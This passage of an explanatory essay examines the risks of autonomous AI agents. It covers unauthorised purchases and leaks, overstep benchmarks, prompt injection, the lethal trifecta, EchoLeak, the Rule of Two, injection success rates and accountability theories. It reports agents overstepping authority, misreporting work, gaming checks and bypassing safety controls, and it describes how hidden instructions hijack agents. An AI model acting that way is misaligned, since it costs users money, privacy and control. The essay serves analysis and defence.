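Operator mistakenly went from searching to buying without the confirmation that OpenAI said was required before any significant or irreversible action. When Fowler logged in to the shops' sites, he didn't realize he was also giving Operator access to the credit cards he had saved there. If the accounts had had no saved cards, Operator could still have compared prices but could not have completed the purchase.

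OpenAI admitted the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised better detection of ambiguous cases that call for user confirmation, which suggests that the safeguard depended on the model's own judgment of when to apply it. With such a safeguard, a misjudgment that leads the model to take a wrong action can also keep it from requesting confirmation. According to AARP, OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT's agent mode requests permission before making a purchase or sending an email.

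In Fowler's other test, Operator made a mistake that did no harm. He asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The page said "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current bill. Because Operator had only reported the figure, Fowler could look at the page and catch the missing minus sign before anything happened. Users can check any chatbot answer in the same way before acting on it.

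An unwanted message can be worse than an unwanted purchase, because a refund can't undo it and it goes out in the user's name. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a user wanted help with a programming error and told the agent to consult a forum. The agent posted a reply containing sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix. A chatbot could have drafted the same reply, but the user would have had to post it and might have noticed the code.

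### Private information, including other people's

People can disclose secrets to a chatbot by pasting them in, but the chatbot replies only to the person typing, so the secrets go no further unless someone passes them on. An agent can fetch material that nobody chose to show it and send that material to someone else. Attackers exploit this combination, but an agent can also disclose secrets when no attacker is involved.

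One task in *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents, was only to move an old database to a new structure. All four agents shown leaked the passwords or keys for the live system, although the work didn't require exposing them. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for a target figure from files in the agent's workspace. An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and then ran out of steps before finishing.

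An agent can expose the personal information of people who had nothing to do with it. One Reddit user reported that an agent had responded with real customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. The business could have limited what the agent could look up, but its customers had no say. They may also never learn of the leak, whereas a buyer soon notices a strange credit card charge, so incident reports probably undercount this kind of harm.

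### Hours spent finding and undoing mistakes

The reservation example comes from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). The title echoes another Reddit user's complaint that doing the work while watching an agent took several times longer than doing it alone. A poor answer from a chatbot also wastes time, but it leaves no altered files or account settings to find and fix.

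The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They looked for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect or want, and excluded pure lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A language model classified the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories and seven groups. In a check against human judgments, the model's labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

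| Group | What it includes | Share of the 6,623 reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Running on without progress, costing too much, stopping early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignoring an instruction, departing from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reporting work that the agent never did | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Going beyond the task, acting without asking, asking needlessly | 15.7% |
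| Social norms | Overconfidence, flattery | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Revealing data to people who should not have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passing a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% |

Within the autonomy group, unsanctioned scope expansion (acting outside the task) made up 7.5% of all reported failures. Taking a consequential step without asking made up 4.2%, bypassing safety or security controls 1.3%, and asking needlessly 1.2%. These are shares of the failures that people described on Reddit, so they don't measure how often agents fail in these ways or what share of users have seen it happen.

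The Reddit reports don't show which failures are more common. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and showed each one scenarios for five of the failure categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of these users had experienced it. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposure of information had experienced it, compared with five of 17 for bypassed controls and 11 of 17 for an agent running on without making progress. These numbers are uncertain too, because each category had at most 17 ratings.

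The survey participants rated bypassed controls and exposed information as the most severe failures, and expected them to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, users' reports leave out many of the most serious cases. The ratings are partly guesswork, though, because almost half came from people who had not experienced the failure they were rating.

Severity ratings may also not reflect the time users lose. One participant reviewed everything an agent had changed, discarded it all and made the intended fix by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious. The most common long-term remedy in the survey, at 36%, was to write better instructions. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this remedy is unreliable in long sessions. Participants proposed tighter permissions more often for failures that involved autonomy. Such permissions would protect users even if the agent lost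 an instruction.

### How often do agents exceed their permission?

Complaints can't show how often agents overstep, because they leave out the tasks that went well. Researchers can calculate that rate from a benchmark, since they know how many tasks they ran. Zhang and colleagues expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into a benchmark of 286 tasks in settings such as travel, finance and healthcare. They defined the scope of each task with an "authorization contract", which lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the specific actions that would go beyond it. In one task, the agent was allowed to read a forum but not post to it. The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, so the benchmark measured whether agents stayed within scope on their own.

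They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents went out of scope in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Runs in which the agent completed the task were about as likely to contain an overstep as runs overall, at 19.1%.

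Of all the oversteps, 36.6% happened in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a test that counted only such harm would have missed them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for suggestions about her inbox and finds that the agent has already deleted some emails. The emails were promotions she didn't want, but they argue that she still lost control over a decision she had kept for herself.

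Harmless oversteps are also useful as warnings of harmful ones. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would do direct harm, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it would not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An agent that deletes promotions without permission might therefore delete important mail about as often. Counting only the oversteps that cause serious loss would discard most of the evidence about how likely such a loss is.

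Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what was authorised, but their data don't support this for ordinary use. They started from cases where agents had already overstepped, and designed every task to put pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item next to those it was supposed to handle. Everyday tasks may seldom involve such pressure. Attacks don't account for the high rate, though. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when the researchers planted a malicious instruction (17.6%).

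Other features of the benchmark could make its figure too low. It counted only the oversteps the researchers had listed beforehand, and each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so it could not capture a long session like Yue's. It is also sometimes debatable whether an action oversteps. In one task, a user wanted the dates of some shows sent to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues and ticket tiers. A human reviewer considered this out of scope, but the AI judge that scored the runs did not. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs both assessed.

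How often an agent oversteps depends on its prompt and the program that runs its model, as well as on the model itself. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of some live passwords. In the matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed only that statement. Across all the tests, three permissive programs had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, depending on the model, while a program that asks before continuing had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the program.

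*SNARE* reports a rate of 19.51%, close to the 19.2% of Zhang and colleagues, but this is only weak confirmation because both studies designed their scenarios to draw out this behaviour.

The well-known incidents are no better as a guide to how often these failures happen. Lemkin had a large audience, Fowler writes for a national newspaper, and Yue's job made her story especially newsworthy. If an agent deletes a less prominent person's email, the news may never report it, and the many errands that go smoothly are not reported either. The incidents do show that these failures happen outside laboratories, and which permissions allowed an error to cause a loss.

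Nobody yet knows how often agents harm people in ordinary use. The companies that run agents are in the best position to find out, because they can count successful tasks as well as failures. They could publish how many purchases, deletions and messages users tried to reverse per thousand tasks, though that figure would leave out disclosures that nobody noticed.

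## Why does more autonomy mean more exposure to attack?

An agent deleted Summer Yue's email without anyone intending harm. An attacker could have caused the same loss on purpose by writing text that the agent would read and mistake for an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need the user's password or access to the user's computer, and the agent only has to do what it is told. This reason for limits would hold even if AI systems had no goals of their own, because the attacker supplies the intention.

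### Instructions and data arrive together

The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model in the same prompt. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably distinguish instructions by their source, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

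Suppose the passenger with the cancelled flight asks an agent to find a hotel, and somebody has hidden a request for a copy of the guest's recent emails in one hotel's web page. A person would never see the request, or would find it absurd. The agent may treat it as part of the job and send the emails, which it can do because it has the passenger's permissions.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a website, and a carelessly written site runs them. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. He writes that a model does not hold commands and data separately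 and only has text from which it predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give some instructions priority or by marking outside text as data. But the model has only learned to tell instructions from data, so it can get the distinction wrong.

More autonomy increases exposure because an agent that chooses what to read will read more material that nobody has vetted. An agent that opens 300 pages gives attackers a hundred times as many chances to plant a malicious instruction as one that opens three. Anthropic says browser agents are especially exposed because every page, embedded document and advertisement could carry such an instruction, and because the agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files. If nobody is watching the agent's steps, it will carry out a strange one before anyone notices.

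Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to steer the agent. Fraudsters also deceive employees, whom companies have always had to trust, but Dykstra (2026) responds in *Accountable partial understanding* that deceiving a colleague takes effort, and that companies recognise it as an attack and train people against it. Steering an agent takes less effort and is less familiar. Scale makes the difference larger, because a thousand agents running on one model may share the same weakness, while employees will react to a fraudulent email in different ways.

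### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, which had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing file. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the system's owner and the user, and it used the owner's authority to carry out the user's request.

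An agent that holds a user's permissions while it reads a stranger's text is in the same position. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an agent that handles a company's purchasing. For convenience, the company gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like the trusted agent's usual work, so the attack takes longer to discover.

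Ordinary access checks do little against this because the agent's credentials are genuine, and a check that looks only at who is making the request will let it through. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells companies that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Programmers can repair a traditional confused deputy, for instance by making it use the requester's permissions for the requester's files, but David C thinks that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers should plan for the confusion rather than expect to remove it.

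### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, offers a simple test for when an agent is open to theft. He calls the dangerous combination the lethal trifecta:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads material that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away.

GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, published a tool for connecting agents to its site, and the tool combined all three. An agent using it could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes where other people would see them. Mitchell's imaginary agent, which reads email and posts on social media, would also combine all three, since anyone can send it an email.

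A better-known case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a security flaw that it named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal material and pass some of it to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw exposed whatever Copilot could access on that employee's behalf, including emails, files and chats. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

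Willison lists 17 security holes of this general kind, made public between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Researchers demonstrated most of them, so the list shows that the attack works on real products but not how often criminals use it. According to Willison, the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. After such a fix, the model could still mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, but the stranger could no longer get data out by that route.

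That remedy depends on one company controlling the whole product. Many users now connect tools from different makers to one agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for doing so. One tool may read a mailbox, another fetch web pages and a third post messages. Each can be sensible by itself, but its maker does not know which other tools the user has combined it with.

### An email assistant under the Rule of Two

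Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's test into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run without human approval or another reliable check on its actions.

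Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox for background and sends replies. An attacker who emails the user could try to make the assistant collect private messages and forward them. Removing any one of the three properties stops the theft, but how much the user loses depends greatly on which one is removed.

| Property removed | Why the theft fails | What the user gives up |
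|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input: the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | The attacker's text never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers, such as new customers |
| Private data: the assistant works in an account with nothing sensitive in it | The text reaches the model, but there is nothing worth stealing | Nearly everything, since the assistant can't see the real inbox |
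| Free action: the assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or sends a draft after the user has checked it | The model may draft the attacker's message, but the program doesn't send it | Replies to strangers while the user is busy or asleep |

The third option is probably best for most people, because the assistant can still read everything, summarise it and prepare answers. The first option also has a gap, because a trusted friend may forward a stranger's email or lose control of an account.

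However, an assistant that cannot send email can still leak data if, for example, it loads images from any address. Willison warns that web page requests, image loads and links that the user clicks can each carry information to an attacker.

Meta's rule is stricter than Willison's test in one respect, because it also covers attackers who might destroy data they can't steal. Willison is concerned with stolen data, so an agent that can delete a whole mailbox but has no outside connection passes his test. Under Meta's rule, deletion counts as changing something, so the same agent has all three properties if it also reads mail from strangers.

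Meta would let a travel-booking agent keep its access to the web and to the customer's details, but would restrict its actions. A person would confirm each reservation or deposit, and the agent would open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself, which could contain private data. The stranded passenger would lose little, but would have to answer the phone to confirm the booking when a seat comes up.

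An agent's properties can also change during a job. An agent might first research on the open web with no access to company systems, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets that access. It never has both at the same time, so it can't send company data out, although an instruction it picked up earlier could still distort its work.

Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection, and says that it doesn't deal with an agent's own mistakes, spam or users who confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't limit autonomy as such. It allows a research agent with no private data to run all day without supervision, but requires a check on an agent with all three properties, even for a short task.

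### When an agent can see every app

At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets, enters the date in the calendar and tells the user's friends. She said it would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messaging app. It would also almost certainly send what it read to a company's servers, because a model powerful enough to do this would not run on the phone.

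Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but their phones have to display the messages in readable form. An agent with access to the whole phone can read them there, so the conversation is no longer private even though the encryption still works. Every app on the phone becomes only as private as the agent and the company that runs it, however careful the app's developers are. The other people in the conversation lose privacy too, even if they never installed the agent.

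All of this can happen without an attacker. If there is one, a system-wide agent is close to the worst case under the Rule of Two, because it holds private data from every app, reads messages from strangers and can send its own messages.

A user who installs a system-wide agent hands over all their Signal messages, past and future, probably without thinking of it as a disclosure. That exposes more than an indiscreet friend who picks out a message to show somebody else, which Signal never prevented. A more convincing objection to Whittaker's argument than the comparison with a friend is that the design could change. The model might run on the phone, which would answer much of her worry about companies, though a hijacked agent could still send messages out. Or the operating system might let each app refuse access. That is a limit on access, and her argument is strongest as a case for such limits.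 It has little force against an agent that runs unattended but can see only a shopping list.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Models resist prompt injection much better than they used to. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. The rate for some rivals reached 92%. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report published with the model's release, gives success rates on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in fifteen.

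The two tests used different attacks, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller than the difference between their results. But comparisons within one test also show improvement. On the newer benchmark, 6.5% of attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts against the previous model, Claude Fable 5, compared with 1.0% against its successor. Other companies' models did worse. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

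The benchmark consists of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, such as stealing data or making payments. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public competitions because they worked against several models, so the benchmark tests models against known attacks. Anthropic left out any model that had been a target in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to it and such models do worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but real attackers can also tailor their attacks to a model.

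Changing the attacks in a benchmark can change the result considerably. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Two months later, with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model.

Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained by running attacks on earlier Claude models in 40 programming scenarios. The attacker then made 200 attempts on each scenario against newer Claude models. The table gives the results with the models' reasoning switched on. The detectors are additional programs that check material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

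| Model | Successful attempts, no detectors | Scenarios broken, no detectors | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios broken, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the best result of any Claude model on the benchmark but the worst of these three against the trained attacker. So a low attack success rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on another, and a newer model isn't necessarily safer against every kind of attack. Anthropic points out that the trained attacker has advantages over a real one, who wouldn't know the exact setting and would risk discovery with each failed attempt.

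The successes were also unevenly spread across scenarios. If each attempt on Fable 5.1 with detectors had the same 2.05% chance, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would break about 39 of them. Only 18 were broken, so some scenarios must be much weaker than average and others much stronger. An owner can tolerate a low average rate of ordinary errors, but an attacker who finds a weak scenario can keep returning to it.

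An agent's exposure to attack also depends on how it operates a computer. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted programming setting. When it used a screen as a person does, with windows and buttons, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure was still 57.1%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded much less often, but screen use was again the weaker setting, at 4.1% within fifteen attempts compared with 0.0% for ordinary tools. An agent that runs errands on shopping and travel sites often has to work through a screen.

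The most encouraging result is that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. According to Anthropic's later system card, some browser attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when the additional safeguards are off.

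### Can anyone solve the problem completely?

David C wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He added that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded that month that the problem may never be fully solved. Meta calls it an unsolved weakness in all language models. In May 2026, the six agencies recommended that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

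David C's reasoning is about how present models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. The better results of 2026 don't refute his reasoning, since he predicted only that some attacks would keep getting through. But they are relevant to the agencies' advice, because a company that uses one of the most resistant models for a moderately sensitive task takes a smaller risk than it would have in 2025, and may reasonably accept it.

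Whether a small risk is acceptable depends on how many people an attacker can reach. If the laboratory success rate of 0.1% held in real use, an email sent to one user would almost certainly fail, but the same email sent to a million users would succeed about a thousand times. Willison similarly criticizes products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in website security that is "very much a failing grade".

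### Replies that are themselves limits

Of the usual replies, only better resistance to attack could remove this reason for limits. That resistance would have to hold against new attacks, not just those in a benchmark, and it does not yet. Until it does, improvements can justify looser limits where the stakes are low or the attacker would get few attempts.

Isolation and permission systems work better than their critics sometimes suggest, but using them means accepting limits on what an agent can do. For example, Claude Code's default mode now combines detectors that inspect incoming material with a second program that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. Blocking those actions can let the agent run with fewer interruptions, so limiting what it can do may give it more autonomy in how it works.

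Some of the strongest protections take away part of what makes a system an agent. David C points to a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. The system plans its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads anything from outside, so a web page can supply a price or a date but cannot add a step. This is close to a workflow, and it suits a job less well when the next step depends on the result of the last one. David C also likes a simpler rule, that a model reading somebody's text should have only that person's privileges while it does so. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

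Isolation can also fail. In her interview for the Institute for Security and Technology, Mitchell described how models that write code sometimes call functions that do not exist in the packages they are using. Attackers have begun to create those functions, so that a call that would otherwise have stopped the program runs their code instead, even inside a sandbox.

Agents also help defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company's models have helped defenders secure critically important software through Project Glasswing, a programme for a restricted group of organisations. A blanket ban on capable agents would lose this benefit. But a model that can find flaws in software can still mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, and it doesn't need access to anyone's mailbox to look for those flaws. Some defensive work does need wide powers, such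 as blocking network traffic or cancelling an employee's access. An agent doing that work reads material that intruders have produced, and an intruder who managed to steer the agent could use its powers against the people it was protecting.

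## Who answers for the harm an agent does?

When an agent harms someone, that person may want an explanation, an apology or their money back. It is often unclear who owes them any of these, because several companies and people contributed to what the agent did. Some people who doubt that AI has goals see this as a separate reason to limit agents' autonomy, since people who never have to answer for an agent's mistakes have little reason to prevent them.

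### Cause, blame and payment

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. A bookkeeper types "pay the March invoices," and the agent wires $40,000 of a bakery's money to a company whose name resembles the supplier's. The recipient ought to return the money but has withdrawn it and disappeared, so the bakery seeks compensation from the parties behind the agent.

| Party | Its part in the payment | Whom it can blame |
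|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trained the model that picked the wrong company | The agent builder, which could have made the program compare names with account numbers |
| Agent builder | Wrote the program around the model and connected it to the payment tool | The model maker, whose model misread a clear invoice, or the firm, which switched off approvals |
| Bookkeeping firm | Bought the agent and let it pay bills unattended | The agent builder, which advertised it for that purpose |
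| Bookkeeper | Typed the request | The firm, which told its staff to use the agent and didn't show them each payment |
| Payment tool provider | Carried out the transfer | The firm, whose valid credentials came with the request |

Every one of these complaints could be fair, because "Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the loss, who deserves blame for it, or who must pay. These meanings overlap in ordinary speech, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out, but in the bakery's case the three questions have different answers.

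All five parties helped cause the loss, since the money would probably have been safe if any of them had acted differently. But a party is to blame only if it did something it shouldn't have or failed to do something it should have. Perhaps none of the five is to blame, given what each knew. Someone can still be responsible for paying without being to blame. The firm may have promised in its contract to refund misdirected payments, and an insurer that had nothing to do with the transfer may cover the cost.

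### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over work from people, there would be more and more harm that nobody answered for. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she and three co-authors, including Cooper and Laufer, restated the argument and applied it to machine learning.

Her best-known point is the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a mishap, its most obvious and immediate causes are often separate from the decisions that led to it. The immediate cause of the bakery's loss was a few words of model output, but the decision that exposed the money may have come months earlier, when a manager at the firm switched off approvals to save time.

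Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program. Separate groups write its parts, some of them at other companies. The program relies on other programs, which may be unreliable, and it can be hard to tell a fault in the software from a fault in the hardware. According to Cooper and colleagues, machine learning adds more people, who frame the task, collect the data, and train, compare and monitor the models. Many builders also start from a model that another company trained for general use. If that company never made clear which uses the model was fit for, it may share the blame when a specialised use goes wrong.

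Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. Calling an error a "bug" makes it sound like a natural hazard. Blaming the computer hides the people behind it, and she compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability in the terms users click through.

Cooper and colleagues think blaming bugs has become a more plausible excuse since 1996, because a statistical model can be expected to make some errors. The model maker can truthfully say that no model picks the right supplier every time. But if everyone knew that, somebody should explain why the system could move $40,000 without a check.

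The problem of many hands is a weaker reason for limiting autonomy than it first appears. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through all these contributors as a solvable technical problem, and they attribute the barriers to how companies make and sell software. Agents can make tracing easier if the program logs every tool call, because an investigator can then find the exact step at which the wrong company's name appeared in the record, which a human clerk may not remember. But the log won't show which of the five parties should have prevented the error, so somebody has to assign that duty.

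### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) made the stronger claim that for some harms nobody can fairly be held responsible, however good the records are. He starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.

With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for what happens in normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible.

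Machines that keep learning after they are sold upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the elevator had changed its own settings in use, and the building's owner knew even less. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed. He adds that it doesn't matter whether such machines are really intelligent, because the gap in responsibility concerns the people who make and use them. Someone who doubts that AI has goals can therefore accept the whole argument.

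The argument fits today's agents imperfectly. Companies usually finish training a language model before they release it, so most agents don't learn on the job as the elevator does. But nobody can predict what a model will do with a particular invoice, and the argument depends on that unpredictability.

Other philosophers reply that such gaps are rare, because people often deserve blame for running a risk even when they couldn't predict the particular harm. A driver who speeds through a village deserves blame for the risk without knowing whether a child will step into the road. The bookkeeping firm couldn't foresee that the bakery's payment would go astray, but it could know that some client's payment eventually would. If it let large payments go out unchecked anyway, it is to blame for that choice.

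Matthias anticipates part of this. He writes that knowing how often elevators work well is no guarantee against a particular error, and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. He also grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning, but calls that a different point. For the bakery, that point probably matters most. Someone took a known risk with the bakery's money, and the bakery has a complaint against them whether or not they controlled the final step.

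Another reply is that people can fill a gap by assigning responsibility in advance. An agent has no authority of its own to move money. Whoever lends it that authority can agree, before it starts, to answer for what it does. If the bookkeeping firm had promised its clients that it would answer for every payment its agent made, the bakery would know whom to ask for an explanation and a refund.

This works well for deciding who pays, but it doesn't put a careful firm at fault. If the firm chose a well-tested agent, kept sensible checks and still lost the money, it would owe the bakery $40,000 without having done anything wrong, and nobody would be to blame. That seems tolerable when the loss is money, and Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. It is harder to accept when someone has died and the family wants to know who was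 at fault, though some deaths in surgery are also nobody's fault.

Matthias thought society had to either live with the gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic. His examples were tasks he thought simpler machines couldn't do, such as exploring planets or diagnosing cancer where there is no specialist. But a person could pay a bakery's bills, or the agent could prepare the payments for a person to release. Where a less autonomous method works nearly as well, Matthias's argument becomes a reason to use it.

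### Blame for the nearest person

Assigning responsibility in advance can also go wrong. The firm could write into its staff rules that each bookkeeper answers for the agent's payments, although the bookkeeper never saw this one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this kind of misplaced blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

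One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which couldn't work without them, returned control to the pilots. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Once the nose was far too high, the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm.

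The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the system gave them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but she objects that responsibility stayed with the crew when control had passed largely to the automated system and its designers. American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft.

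Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so it shows that blame can be misplaced but not how often. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who couldn't have known anything was wrong. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and an operator was visibly at the controls.

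The bookkeeper is in roughly that position, with their name in the log next to the request. An approval step could make this worse by attaching a person's name to every payment, even when they had no real chance to check it. A rule that somebody must answer for the harm is therefore incomplete unless it also requires that person to have had the power to prevent it.

### OpenAI's proposal for at least one accountable party

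*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, gives an example of the same circle of blame. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed the system could have required approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the booking, so each can blame the others.

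The paper proposes that "at least one human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone always has a reason to prevent it. That entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, but never the AI system alone. To decide who is accountable, Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, so that people can see who departed from them after an accident. The right division of responsibility would depend on how the agent is used. A hospital doctor who uses a diagnostic agent might bear more responsibility than the company that supplies it, while a company that sells the same tool directly to patients might bear more than the patients.

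Under the proposal, at least one of the five parties in the bakery case would have to answer for the loss. But the proposal's two parts can conflict. If every party followed the agreed practices and the money still went astray, none could be blamed for departing from them, yet the principle requires somebody to be accountable. The principle needs a default, such as a rule that the company that deployed the agent pays when no one else is at fault. Shavit and colleagues don't choose one, and say they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability. OpenAI develops models and deploys agents, so the choice would directly affect it.

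The word "direct" also excludes some harms. The proposal covers a refund for the plane ticket but would not cover the slow loss of a skill or a job to agents.

### How the law manages without intentions

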